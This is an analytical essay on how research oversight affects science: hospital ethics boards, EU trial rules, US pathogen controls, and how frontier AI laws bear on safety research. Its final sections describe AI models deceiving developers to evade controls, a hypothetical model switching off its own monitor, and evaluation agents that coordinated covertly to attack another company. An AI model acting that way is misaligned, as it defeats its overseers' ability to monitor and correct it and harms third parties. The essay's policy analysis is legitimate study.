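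The burden might have been much greater. According to Relias Media, OHRP at first wanted consent from every patient and board approval for each of 67 hospitals. A commentator on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog expected some hospitals without boards to drop out, and worried most about a chilling effect on similar work elsewhere. Nobody has counted the projects that other hospitals then decided not to attempt.

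The number of infections the programme prevented is uncertain as well. The Michigan study compared the same units before and after the programme, with no control group, so it couldn't separate the effect of the checklist from other improvements. England tried a similar programme from 2009 to 2011. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reported that infections in adult units fell by 60%. The evaluation, *Matching Michigan*, concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend. There is some evidence of an effect in Michigan, where Allison Lipitz-Snyderman and her colleagues reported in 2011 that deaths among older intensive care patients had fallen more than in neighbouring states.

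Those doubts lend some support to OHRP's claim that the programme was a real experiment, whose result nobody knew in advance. They are also a reason for more experiments of this kind.

Other pauses have lasted longer. In 2002, a trial comparing two ways to manage fluids in patients with injured lungs stopped for about a year while OHRP examined complaints about the researchers' work. Michael Matthay, an intensive care specialist, says in MDedge that the pause delayed results that later significantly affected patient care.

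### One study before many boards

One board reviewed the Michigan project. Traditionally, a study at many hospitals was reviewed by a separate board at each one, so such studies show how differently boards can treat the same plan.

Lee Green and colleagues (2006) described seeking ethics approval for an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites granted that. Thirty-one sent it to a full board, one declared it exempt although it didn't qualify, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

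Most of the effort spent on ethics review didn't improve the study. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mainly to change the wording of the consent form, and only 12% asked for changes to procedure or substance. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

William Burman and colleagues (2003) studied local ethics review of two tuberculosis trials at 25 sites. Approval took a median of about 105 days. Boards made dozens of changes to a typical consent form. About 85% of the changes didn't affect the form's meaning, and some introduced errors.

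Both teams documented their own applications, and researchers whose reviews go smoothly are less likely to write a paper about them. The differences between boards are still hard to dismiss, because every site reviewed the same study. With Green's median delay, the hypothetical $2 million safety study would lose about $200,000 instead of earning $400,000.

Sarsons (2022), in *Balancing Risk and Rewards*, registered an experiment to test which features of a study make boards cautious. She and her colleagues planned to show about 900 people three hypothetical studies each, with randomly varied features, and ask them to score their concerns. A University of Chicago board approved the experiment in April 2021, and data collection was due to run from April to June 2022. The registry entry contains no results and still lists the experiment as in development.

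### Academic trials after the European directive

In 2001 the European Union adopted a directive on clinical trials of medicines, which member states had to apply from May 2004. Every trial then needed authorisation from a national regulator, a favourable opinion from an ethics committee and a legally responsible sponsor. Drug companies had departments for this work, but in many countries a university doctor comparing two old cancer drugs had previously faced much lighter requirements.

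Julie Hearn and Richard Sullivan (2007) surveyed units that run non-commercial cancer trials in Britain. They found that the EU Clinical Trials Directive had roughly doubled the cost of a trial and delayed its start. The units disliked the law and may have exaggerated its effects, but the increase in cost would still be large if they had overstated it somewhat.

When the European Commission proposed replacing the directive in 2012, it reported that applications for trials had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011. The average delay before a trial began had risen by 90%, to 152 days, and administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors had risen by 98%. The fall in applications is limited evidence of the directive's effect, because the period measured starts three years after the directive took effect and includes a financial crisis. The Commission also warned against attributing the whole fall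 to the directive.

The best way to test whether a rule deters research is to track the number of studies from well before the rule takes effect. Lise Berendt and colleagues (2008) classified trial applications to the Danish Medicines Agency from 1993 to 2006 as academic or commercial. Academic trials had been declining since 1993, and the EU Clinical Trials Directive made no visible difference to the trend. This may be because publicly funded units at Danish university hospitals helped researchers meet the new standards. A country without that help could have lost trials. The study also covers only two years after the change, so it could not show a decline that took longer to appear.

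### What researchers say about boards

The surveys are easier to misuse than the counts. For *Principal Investigator Views of the IRB System* (2008), Whitney, Alcser and colleagues e-mailed American researchers with federal grants for work on people. In the main round, 26 of 180 replied (14%). Two replies from a pilot brought the total to 28.

Fifteen respondents criticised consent forms as too long or incomprehensible. Seven thought that boards put something other than protecting participants first, such as protecting the institution from lawsuits. A neurologist wrote that the burden of review discouraged young people from entering clinical research, and another respondent described a health department board that wouldn't approve research on smoking because it was "too politically hot". Others were content, and one liked having to think through every ethical problem in advance. Whitney and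 colleagues say they can't tell from their data how common any of these opinions is.

The survey had a low response rate, and it went only to people who currently had grants for research on people, so it left out anyone who had given up such research. UW–Madison's survey of its own researchers had a much higher response rate, 47.6% (590 replies), but only those with an active study in the previous two years were eligible, so neither survey could have found a researcher who had switched to studying mice to avoid the board.

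Some researchers conceal their work instead of dropping it. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) summarises accounts that Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher collected in 2005. One researcher regularly began collecting data before approval because reviews took too long. Others padded their applications with dull detail and left out the controversial parts. Another, whose plan a review board had refused twice, published a paper with contrived data and claimed that the work had followed the board's requirements.

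Koocher said he and Keith-Spiegel sent more than 1,000 questionnaires and got roughly 400 to 600 back. They invited stories and altered some before publication, so the accounts show that concealment happens but not how often. *The Ethics Police*, a study of how boards see their own power, adds that researchers who feel unfairly treated may be more likely to feel justified in avoiding the rules. A regulator that only counts applications can't tell a researcher who abandoned a study from one who carried on without permission.

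Researchers may also expect review to go worse than it does. *Research approvals iceberg* reports that its authors have never met anyone who looked forward to applying for approval, though some applicants said afterwards that it had gone smoothly and even been useful. Deterrence depends on the expectation, because researchers decide whether to apply before they find out how the review will go.

### The case for review

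Many researchers support the boards. All 28 of Whitney's respondents accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that participants need proper treatment, including the two whose comments on the system were entirely negative. One respondent was glad to do the paperwork because a careless colleague could otherwise get everyone's research shut down. In another survey, *Investigators hold less favorable views of IRB than do research assistants* (2008), every group viewed the board favourably, although lead researchers were less enthusiastic than their assistants.

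Johns Hopkins had reason to fear a shutdown. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study. OHRP staff and outside experts visited the university that July (OHRP, 2001). The agency found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published reports linking the chemical to lung damage. It suspended most federally funded research on people at Hopkins, and the university called the order "paralyzing", according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. Hopkins was able to restart much of the work within days. The episode may help explain why the university halted Pronovost's project so quickly six years later.

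Roche's death supports the case for checking a researcher's judgment, but it is weaker evidence for boards as they work in practice, because a board had approved the study. Injuries that boards prevented would be better evidence, but they are as hard to detect as the research that boards deterred.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* examined 198 papers on ethics review. About three-quarters assessed its administration, half reported the views of board members, and only seven, or 4%, studied participants. In 2023, half a century after the US review system began, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the health department look for ways to measure how well boards protect people.

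Without such a measure, boards can grow stricter unnoticed. Honeycutt and Weiss describe an experiment by the psychologist David Levari in which people acted as reviewers. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the reviewers began to reject ambiguous ones they had earlier approved. The participants weren't trained board members, and real boards have rules to follow, but the result suggests that reviewers who rarely see a dangerous study may start to find danger in ordinary ones.

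### What the reforms changed

The obvious remedy for conflicting boards is to use a single board. Since January 2018 the US National Institutes of Health has required this for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally funded multi-site studies in January 2020. The best figures on the likely savings come from an earlier, voluntary scheme. Todd Wagner and colleagues (2010) compared cancer researchers whose hospitals used a central board with those who relied on local boards. Review by the central board was about 34 days faster and saved research staff about six hours per new study. With the number of hospitals then taking part, those savings didn't cover the board's running costs. The hospitals had also chosen to join, so they may already have been better organised.

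A single ethics decision doesn't remove the need for other permissions. *Research approvals iceberg* reports that 89 professionals were involved in approving one "low-key" study in England.

In 2014 the EU adopted a regulation to replace its directive, but the regulation began to apply only in January 2022, after long delays in building the online portal. A sponsor now sends one application for all the countries in a trial, and the countries share much of the assessment. If a country misses its deadline to decide, the shared conclusion generally stands as its decision. Sponsors get at most twelve days to answer a question, and their application lapses if they miss the deadline, which is hard on a university team with one part-time administrator.

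Results so far are discouraging, but they are weak evidence of the regulation's effect. A 2024 report for the European drug industry found that the region's share of new commercial trials worldwide fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. Most of that decade came before the new rules, the region's share can fall simply because China runs more trials, and the figures leave out academic research.

From January 2019, the revised Common Rule also took more low-risk work away from boards. It widened the exemptions for surveys and interviews, added one for harmless behavioural experiments with consenting adults, and ended yearly re-approval for most minimal-risk studies. The final rule left out two 2015 proposals that were closer to the Michigan case. One would have excluded some quality-improvement projects, and the other would have created an online tool to tell researchers whether a study was exempt.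 The tool would have worked as a safe harbour, because anyone who answered its questions accurately could have relied on the result. Without these changes, a team that wanted to test a new checklist would still depend on its board to classify the project correctly.

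## What controls on dangerous-pathogen research show

Unlike ethics boards, which protect the people who take part in a study, controls on dangerous pathogens protect everyone else, since a leak or theft from a laboratory could kill people who never knew the study existed.

Dangerous-pathogen research is the regulated field closest to AI safety research. A team that wants to test an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, expose animals to it and keep it away from thieves. An AI developer is in much the same position when it tests a model with the safeguards removed. The worst American case of misuse seems to have come from inside a defence laboratory. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades at the US Army's infectious disease institute. He died in 2008, before prosecutors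 could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him.

Pathogen research is an imperfect comparison for AI development. Most academic pathogen research depends on government grants, so an agency can stop it by withholding money, whereas the big AI developers fund their own work. Pathogen laboratories also don't sell their pathogens to the public, as AI developers do with their models. Even so, IAPS's *Catching bugs* examines the American pathogen rules as a guide to regulating AI and concludes that their overall effect is positive.

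### Registration, clearance and inspection

The United States calls the pathogens and toxins it controls most tightly "select agents". The controls began after Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone in 1995. No law forbade the order, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. A 1996 law made laboratories register if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they merely kept one. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, when the FBI asked in 2001 for a list of every laboratory holding anthrax, it probably got an incomplete one. Morse helped design the 1996 rules, so he is well informed but not neutral.

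Since Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, a laboratory has had to register before it may possess, use or transfer a select agent. The FBI checks everyone who would have access for grounds for disqualification, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. Government inspectors visit the site. Anyone who keeps a select agent without a peaceful purpose faces up to ten years in prison. By the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

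Registration approves a laboratory and its staff in advance, and the laboratory can then choose most of its own experiments. The exceptions are "restricted experiments", such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, which need permission in advance. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted four reported violations of that rule, two of which led to fines of between $40,000 and $1 million.

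At first the rules treated every listed agent alike, although some are far more dangerous than others. In 2012 the government put 13 of them in a top tier, where laboratories need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing assessment of their staff. Tiered review is supposed to match effort to risk, but it can also tighten more easily than it loosens. According to *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, the government has changed the top tier only twice since 2012, both times to add to it, and has published no criteria for moving an agent down.

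### What happened to research on anthrax and Ebola

The most careful measurement is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). It compares published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules did not cover, as a control.

After 2002, more papers on anthrax and Ebola appeared each year, more people wrote them, and new authors entered the field at a higher rate. The networks of institutions that published together grew, and research did not concentrate in a few large laboratories, although people had expected it to. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola. For anthrax it shrank, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This decline is odd if the rules caused it, because they are strictest for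 laboratories that hold the live organism.

Two measures got worse. Authors left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in the control group, though Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who had finished their degrees. Morse also reports that the number of papers per million dollars of research funding fell.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Earlier output as a multiple of later |
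|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (no rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If costs in the regulated fields had followed the same trend, that would explain part of their increase, leaving a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Elizabeth Casman, a co-author of the study, blamed paperwork. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, she described scientists who said their work took twice as long and who had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. In an earlier survey that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades.

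But the letters that led to the rules also led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to raise its biodefence spending from tens of millions of dollars to more than $1.5 billion in about two years. The total number of papers is therefore a poor test of deterrence, because the extra funding can hide any loss of work caused by the rules. At the rates in the table, a tenfold increase in anthrax funding would produce 76% more papers even as the number of papers per dollar fell by 82%.

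The surge in funding also makes output per dollar an unreliable measure. Some of the money went to new buildings or vaccine development, which produces fewer papers than basic science. Morse adds that the price of laboratory animals rose, that animal studies in high-security laboratories are expensive, and that universities were moving more of their scientists' salaries onto grants. Another reason for doubt is that costs rose far more for anthrax than for Ebola, although the same rules applied to both before 2012. The rules may have added less to the cost of Ebola research because its laboratories already had the highest level of containment, or anthrax may have attracted more money than its researchers could use well.

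*Klebsiella* can't settle the question because research on it was subject to neither the select-agent rules nor the funding surge. A better control would be a pathogen that received the extra funding but wasn't covered by the rules. NIH also gave biodefence priority to West Nile virus and *Salmonella*, neither of which is a select agent. If their output per dollar fell as far as Ebola's, that would suggest the rules caused little of Ebola's decline.

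### Laboratories that gave up the work

A study of publications provides little information about laboratories that rarely publish, such as the state laboratories that identify suspicious powders. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with people at universities, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after new rules in 2005, and others gave it up after the 2012 changes. A major factor was the cost of security equipment, which was about as expensive to maintain as to buy.

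Whether a laboratory kept its registration or top-tier status depended partly on its layout. Universities could rearrange their rooms so that few people had access to the most dangerous agents, and then clear only those people, at a cost that could exceed $2,000 each. Many public health and veterinary laboratories are open and shared, so they would have had to clear nearly all their staff. Several gave up their top-tier status or their registration. At least one large drug company closed some of its own laboratories and hired contractors, who passed the cost on to the government through higher fees. This may be one way the rules reduced the number of papers per federal dollar.

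Berger and colleagues didn't try to measure how common any of this was, and they write that almost no quantitative data exist on the research lost. Their interviews are good evidence that laboratories left, but not of how many. Registration figures don't settle the number either. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, when the government issued the rules, it expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one $23,400 to $730,400. Ten years later, just over 400 had registered. Some of the difference must be laboratories that destroyed or gave away their samples, but the forecast may also have been too high.

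When the laws passed, more than one prominent scientist announced that they would stop working with select agents. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described the prosecution of Tom Foral, a graduate student who had kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. Such a case could plausibly frighten scientists at other laboratories, but nobody has measured whether it did. One anthrax expert told Grant that it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research", but the number of anthrax papers was rising in those years. And in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said that the government should regulate these agents.

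The benefit of these controls is just as hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 727 incidents of loss or accidental release and no thefts. The absence of thefts could mean that the security worked, or that hardly anyone tried to steal from the laboratories.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The select-agent rules mostly control who may hold a pathogen, while the next American measure targeted particular experiments. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new ability. The work was meant to show health officials which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals, so that they could watch for them in wild strains.

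In the summer of 2014, three lapses at government laboratories came to light. One laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, another had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 earlier in the year, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

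The pause covered 21 NIH projects. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, and NIH exempted ten. Several of the exempted projects were adapting MERS, a coronavirus that had begun killing people in the Middle East in 2012, to infect mice. Ordinary mice can't catch it, so scientists had no cheap animal in which to test drugs. The pause covered this work because adapting the virus to mice makes it more harmful to a mammal, although it doesn't make the virus more dangerous to people. Researchers published a mouse model of severe MERS in 2016 and later used the mouse-adapted virus to test the antiviral remdesivir. Without an exemption, the pause would have delayed this preparation for a pandemic. The other eleven projects, eight on influenza and three on MERS, stayed paused until December 2017.

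Researchers and NIH sometimes negotiated over whether the pause covered a project. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, whether its planned experiments were covered. EcoHealth argued that they weren't, and NIH agreed on the condition that EcoHealth stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later said that one experiment had exceeded that limit and that EcoHealth had not reported it immediately, which EcoHealth disputed. A numerical limit set in advance is clearer than "reasonably expect", but NIH relied on the researchers to report when they exceeded it.

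In the meantime, NIH's biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function work was risky enough to need extra oversight. A new framework replaced the pause in December 2017. Under it, a panel in the health department would review any proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, before NIH funded it. The panel reviewed only three projects in its first few years, and approved flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The number may have been small because researchers stopped proposing such experiments, because the definition was narrow, or because NIH staff referred too few. The public record isn't enough to determine which, because it doesn't list the proposals that NIH considered and did not refer.

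### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House merged this framework with its older rules on "dual-use" research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. Under the new policy, universities would oversee certain kinds of experiment on a longer list of agents, and a federal department would also review work that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions had a year to prepare.

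On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months. NIH issued a notice in June 2025 on terminating or suspending such work, and Nature reported that summer that the agency had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including some on tuberculosis.

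The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" do these things may still get federal money, but only after review by the researcher's institution and then by a single federal panel. The panel should decide within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited review for emergencies and national security.

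Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, which are easy to check but miss anything new. The 2026 policy covers any biological agent, and institutions that receive federal money must assess all their life sciences research against it. Berger and colleagues had already warned that the cost of such a review depends on how many projects people must screen, not how many turn out to be covered. The policy is also loosely worded. It requires researchers seeking approval to write a plan for reducing the risk, yet defines such a plan as one not meant to let the reviewed research go ahead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

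A researcher whose virus unexpectedly meets the policy's definition of banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The researcher and the institution can lose up to five years of federal funding for failing to recognise and report it, so not looking is no defence. The federal panel may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not covered. But the policy does not explicitly protect someone who reports promptly, and that person still loses the experiment. A scientist might therefore reasonably choose a project that could not produce such a result.

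The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Researchers may therefore still design a dangerous virus on a computer, but the rules apply if they make it in a laboratory.

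Most claims about the ban's effects are predictions. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. The society represents researchers whose work is at stake, and it commented within days of the announcement. The suspensions that began in 2025 are the documented effect. They continue until agencies issue guidance and set up the new review, which officials planned for mid-November 2026, so a laboratory whose work turns out to be permissible could have waited eighteen months to find out.

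### Whether the lost experiments were worth having

One reading of this history is that the rules deprived the country of useful preparation. The National Academies credit earlier research on what are now select agents with vaccines and treatments for smallpox, anthrax and Ebola, and the MERS mice show how a broad definition can restrict work that almost everybody wants. Another reading is that the right experiments stopped. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against such work, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and is content for reviewers to handle the grey areas case by case.

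Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the small chance of a pandemic by its likely death toll and estimated that a year of such flu work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Fouchier replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would begin there less than once in billions of years. Both sides used records of past laboratory accidents but disagreed about how far those records applied to a modern, specialised facility. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are even roughly right, few scientific benefits could justify the work, whereas almost any benefit would if Fouchier is right.

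Supporters and critics of gain-of-function work also disagree about whether safer methods could replace it. Critics say that scientists can learn much of the same from weakened viruses, single viral proteins or strains already circulating. That claim is easier to check than the odds of a pandemic. Researchers could follow the eleven projects that stayed paused until 2017 and find out whether each team answered its question by a safer method, whether a foreign laboratory did the original experiment, or whether the question stayed open. They would then need to find out whether the missing answers would have been useful. For example, they could check whether officials judging the danger of H5N1 in American dairy cattle in 2024 relied on mutations that the ferret experiments had identified or on ones already known from infected people and animals.

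Such a check would be more convincing if independent scientists had rated each project's likely benefit before anyone knew how it turned out. The panel set up under the 2026 policy must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and could include these ratings along with the safer alternatives it considered. The reports would still leave out experiments that scientists never proposed.

On the second reading, the pause and perhaps the ban can be defended, because both chose their targets by risk. The select-agent rules are much harder to defend this way. A veterinary laboratory that gave up its registration because of its open floor plan wasn't doing riskier or less useful work than a university that could put up a wall. Nobody argues that identifying anthrax in a dead cow is too dangerous to be worth doing, so when a laboratory stops doing it because of the cost of alarms and background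 checks, that is clearly a loss on either reading.

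## How current rules on frontier AI bear on safety research

The 2026 pathogen policy lets a federal panel refuse to fund a single experiment, but no rule on frontier AI in force in December 2026 works that way. Unless a study involves human volunteers or real pathogens, a developer in the United States or Europe can begin it without an official's permission. The AI rules apply to companies and the models they release, so they affect safety research through staff time, reporting duties and what happens to a company after a bad finding.

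| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | A framework similar to California's, with annual audits |
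| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement due from August 2026 | Model evaluations, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; companies may give the government up to 30 days' early access |

### Which rules are mandatory reviews

The three state laws and the EU Act are mandatory, but they mostly use the looser forms of review. In California and New York, companies must disclose documents but don't need approval for a model or a study. Illinois adds a periodic audit. The EU regulator has more power. It can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw one, but it acts after a release and doesn't approve models beforehand.

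Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework for early access rather than a mandatory review. That part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in all but name. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. A White House official told CNBC that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Even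 if Conner and De Mooy are right, the pressure applies to releases, and a company doesn't need the government's consent to run an experiment.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. The permit bill and the Gottheimer bill would require prior approval or something close to it, but the milder FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, may have the most bipartisan support. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on those subjects. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November,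 but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Developers that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year have further duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that these developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Each violation of the framework can cost the developer up to $1 million.

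Making safety commitments legally binding gives companies a reason to do the tests they have promised, but also a reason to promise fewer. A company breaks the law if it commits to an expensive study of whether its model can help with a pathogen and then skips it, while one that commits only to "appropriate testing" has more leeway over which tests to run. The maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, so embarrassment probably matters more to companies than the money.

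When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. The summary doesn't have to include exploratory research done outside the framework, though the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it, so a company can bring in red-teamers without first publishing a report.

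Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death after somebody steals a model. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Under the enacted law, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

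If researchers set up a fake task in which a model could switch off its own monitor, and it does so, they have no incident to report, because they designed the test to find out whether it would. If the same model switches off a monitor while writing the company's software, and the danger is serious enough, the company has 15 days to report it to the state. Without this exception for tests, every test that found deception could have led to a report, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against running such tests.

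The exception is narrower than a research exemption because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and models sometimes surprise researchers who are testing something else. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's account of how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early May, agents in a security evaluation were struggling with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception wouldn't clearly apply if any of this amounted to deceiving OpenAI. Breaking into another company is a critical safety incident only if it does harm on the scale the law requires.

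Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules. The state will publish only an annual summary of anonymised, combined details, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Reporting confidentially is less damaging to the company than publication would be, but a plaintiff can still demand the same documents in a lawsuit, as Meta's opponents did.

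Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. That could include risks from the safety team's experiments. Staff who assess or manage these risks are protected if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. A manager therefore can't be sure of suppressing an unwelcome finding. Managers might respond by telling fewer people about findings or starting fewer studies, but if cancelling a study breaks the company's framework, the employee who would have run it can report that too.

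Most of these costs apply per company or per new model, whereas ethics review requires an application for every study. Under SB 53, a developer that has already written its framework can run another forty small studies without applying for approval of each one. In the earlier formula, K is therefore close to zero for each additional study. The possible effect of a study's result on a release or a lawsuit could still deter the developer from running it.

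### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as quite similar apart from this deadline and New York's more detailed framework. Researchers can spend weeks working out whether a model deceived them or just made a mistake. With three days, a company will either report many events that turn out to be harmless or have someone screen odd behaviour as it appears, and either way the work falls on the people who study models. A developer operating in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

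The version of the bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have been harder on research than the amended law. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable event if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It had no exception for tests, although safety researchers spend much of their time provoking this behaviour. Legislators later amended the law to bring it closer to California's.

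Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, which California does not. An audit would give companies a reason to keep better records of their tests, since an auditor can't check unrecorded tests. It would also take staff time every year, even when the company found nothing. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 has already inspired legislation in New York and Illinois, and Utah may follow. State representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill there on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

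### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act has the clearest research exemption of the laws in force. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another article excludes models developed solely for scientific research. A company that trains a deceptive model to study deception, and never sells it, should therefore be exempt from the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

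The exemption helps much less with a model that the company intends to sell. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the provider to do safety research on the model, including evaluations and adversarial testing. The details are in a Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have signed. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, have to show by other means that they comply with the Act.

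The Code is the strongest legal source of demand for costly safety research at present. Kodama and Chen summarise what it says evaluators should have, where appropriate:

- access to the model's internal activity and to a version with few safeguards, if the company can provide these securely
- documentation, which may include training data and earlier results
- at least twenty business days with the model before release, as a recommendation
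- enough computing power, staff and engineering help

The company should also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This exemption saves effort on minor updates and rewards a company for gathering enough evidence to show that two models are comparable. It might also tempt a company to split a large improvement into several small ones so that none needs an outside evaluator.

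The company sends the findings from these evaluations to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model, and may publish a shorter version. Incidents have separate reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, and Kodama and Chen's summary gives no exception for a breach during a test. It is uncertain whether the research exemption would cover a breach by a model not yet on the market.

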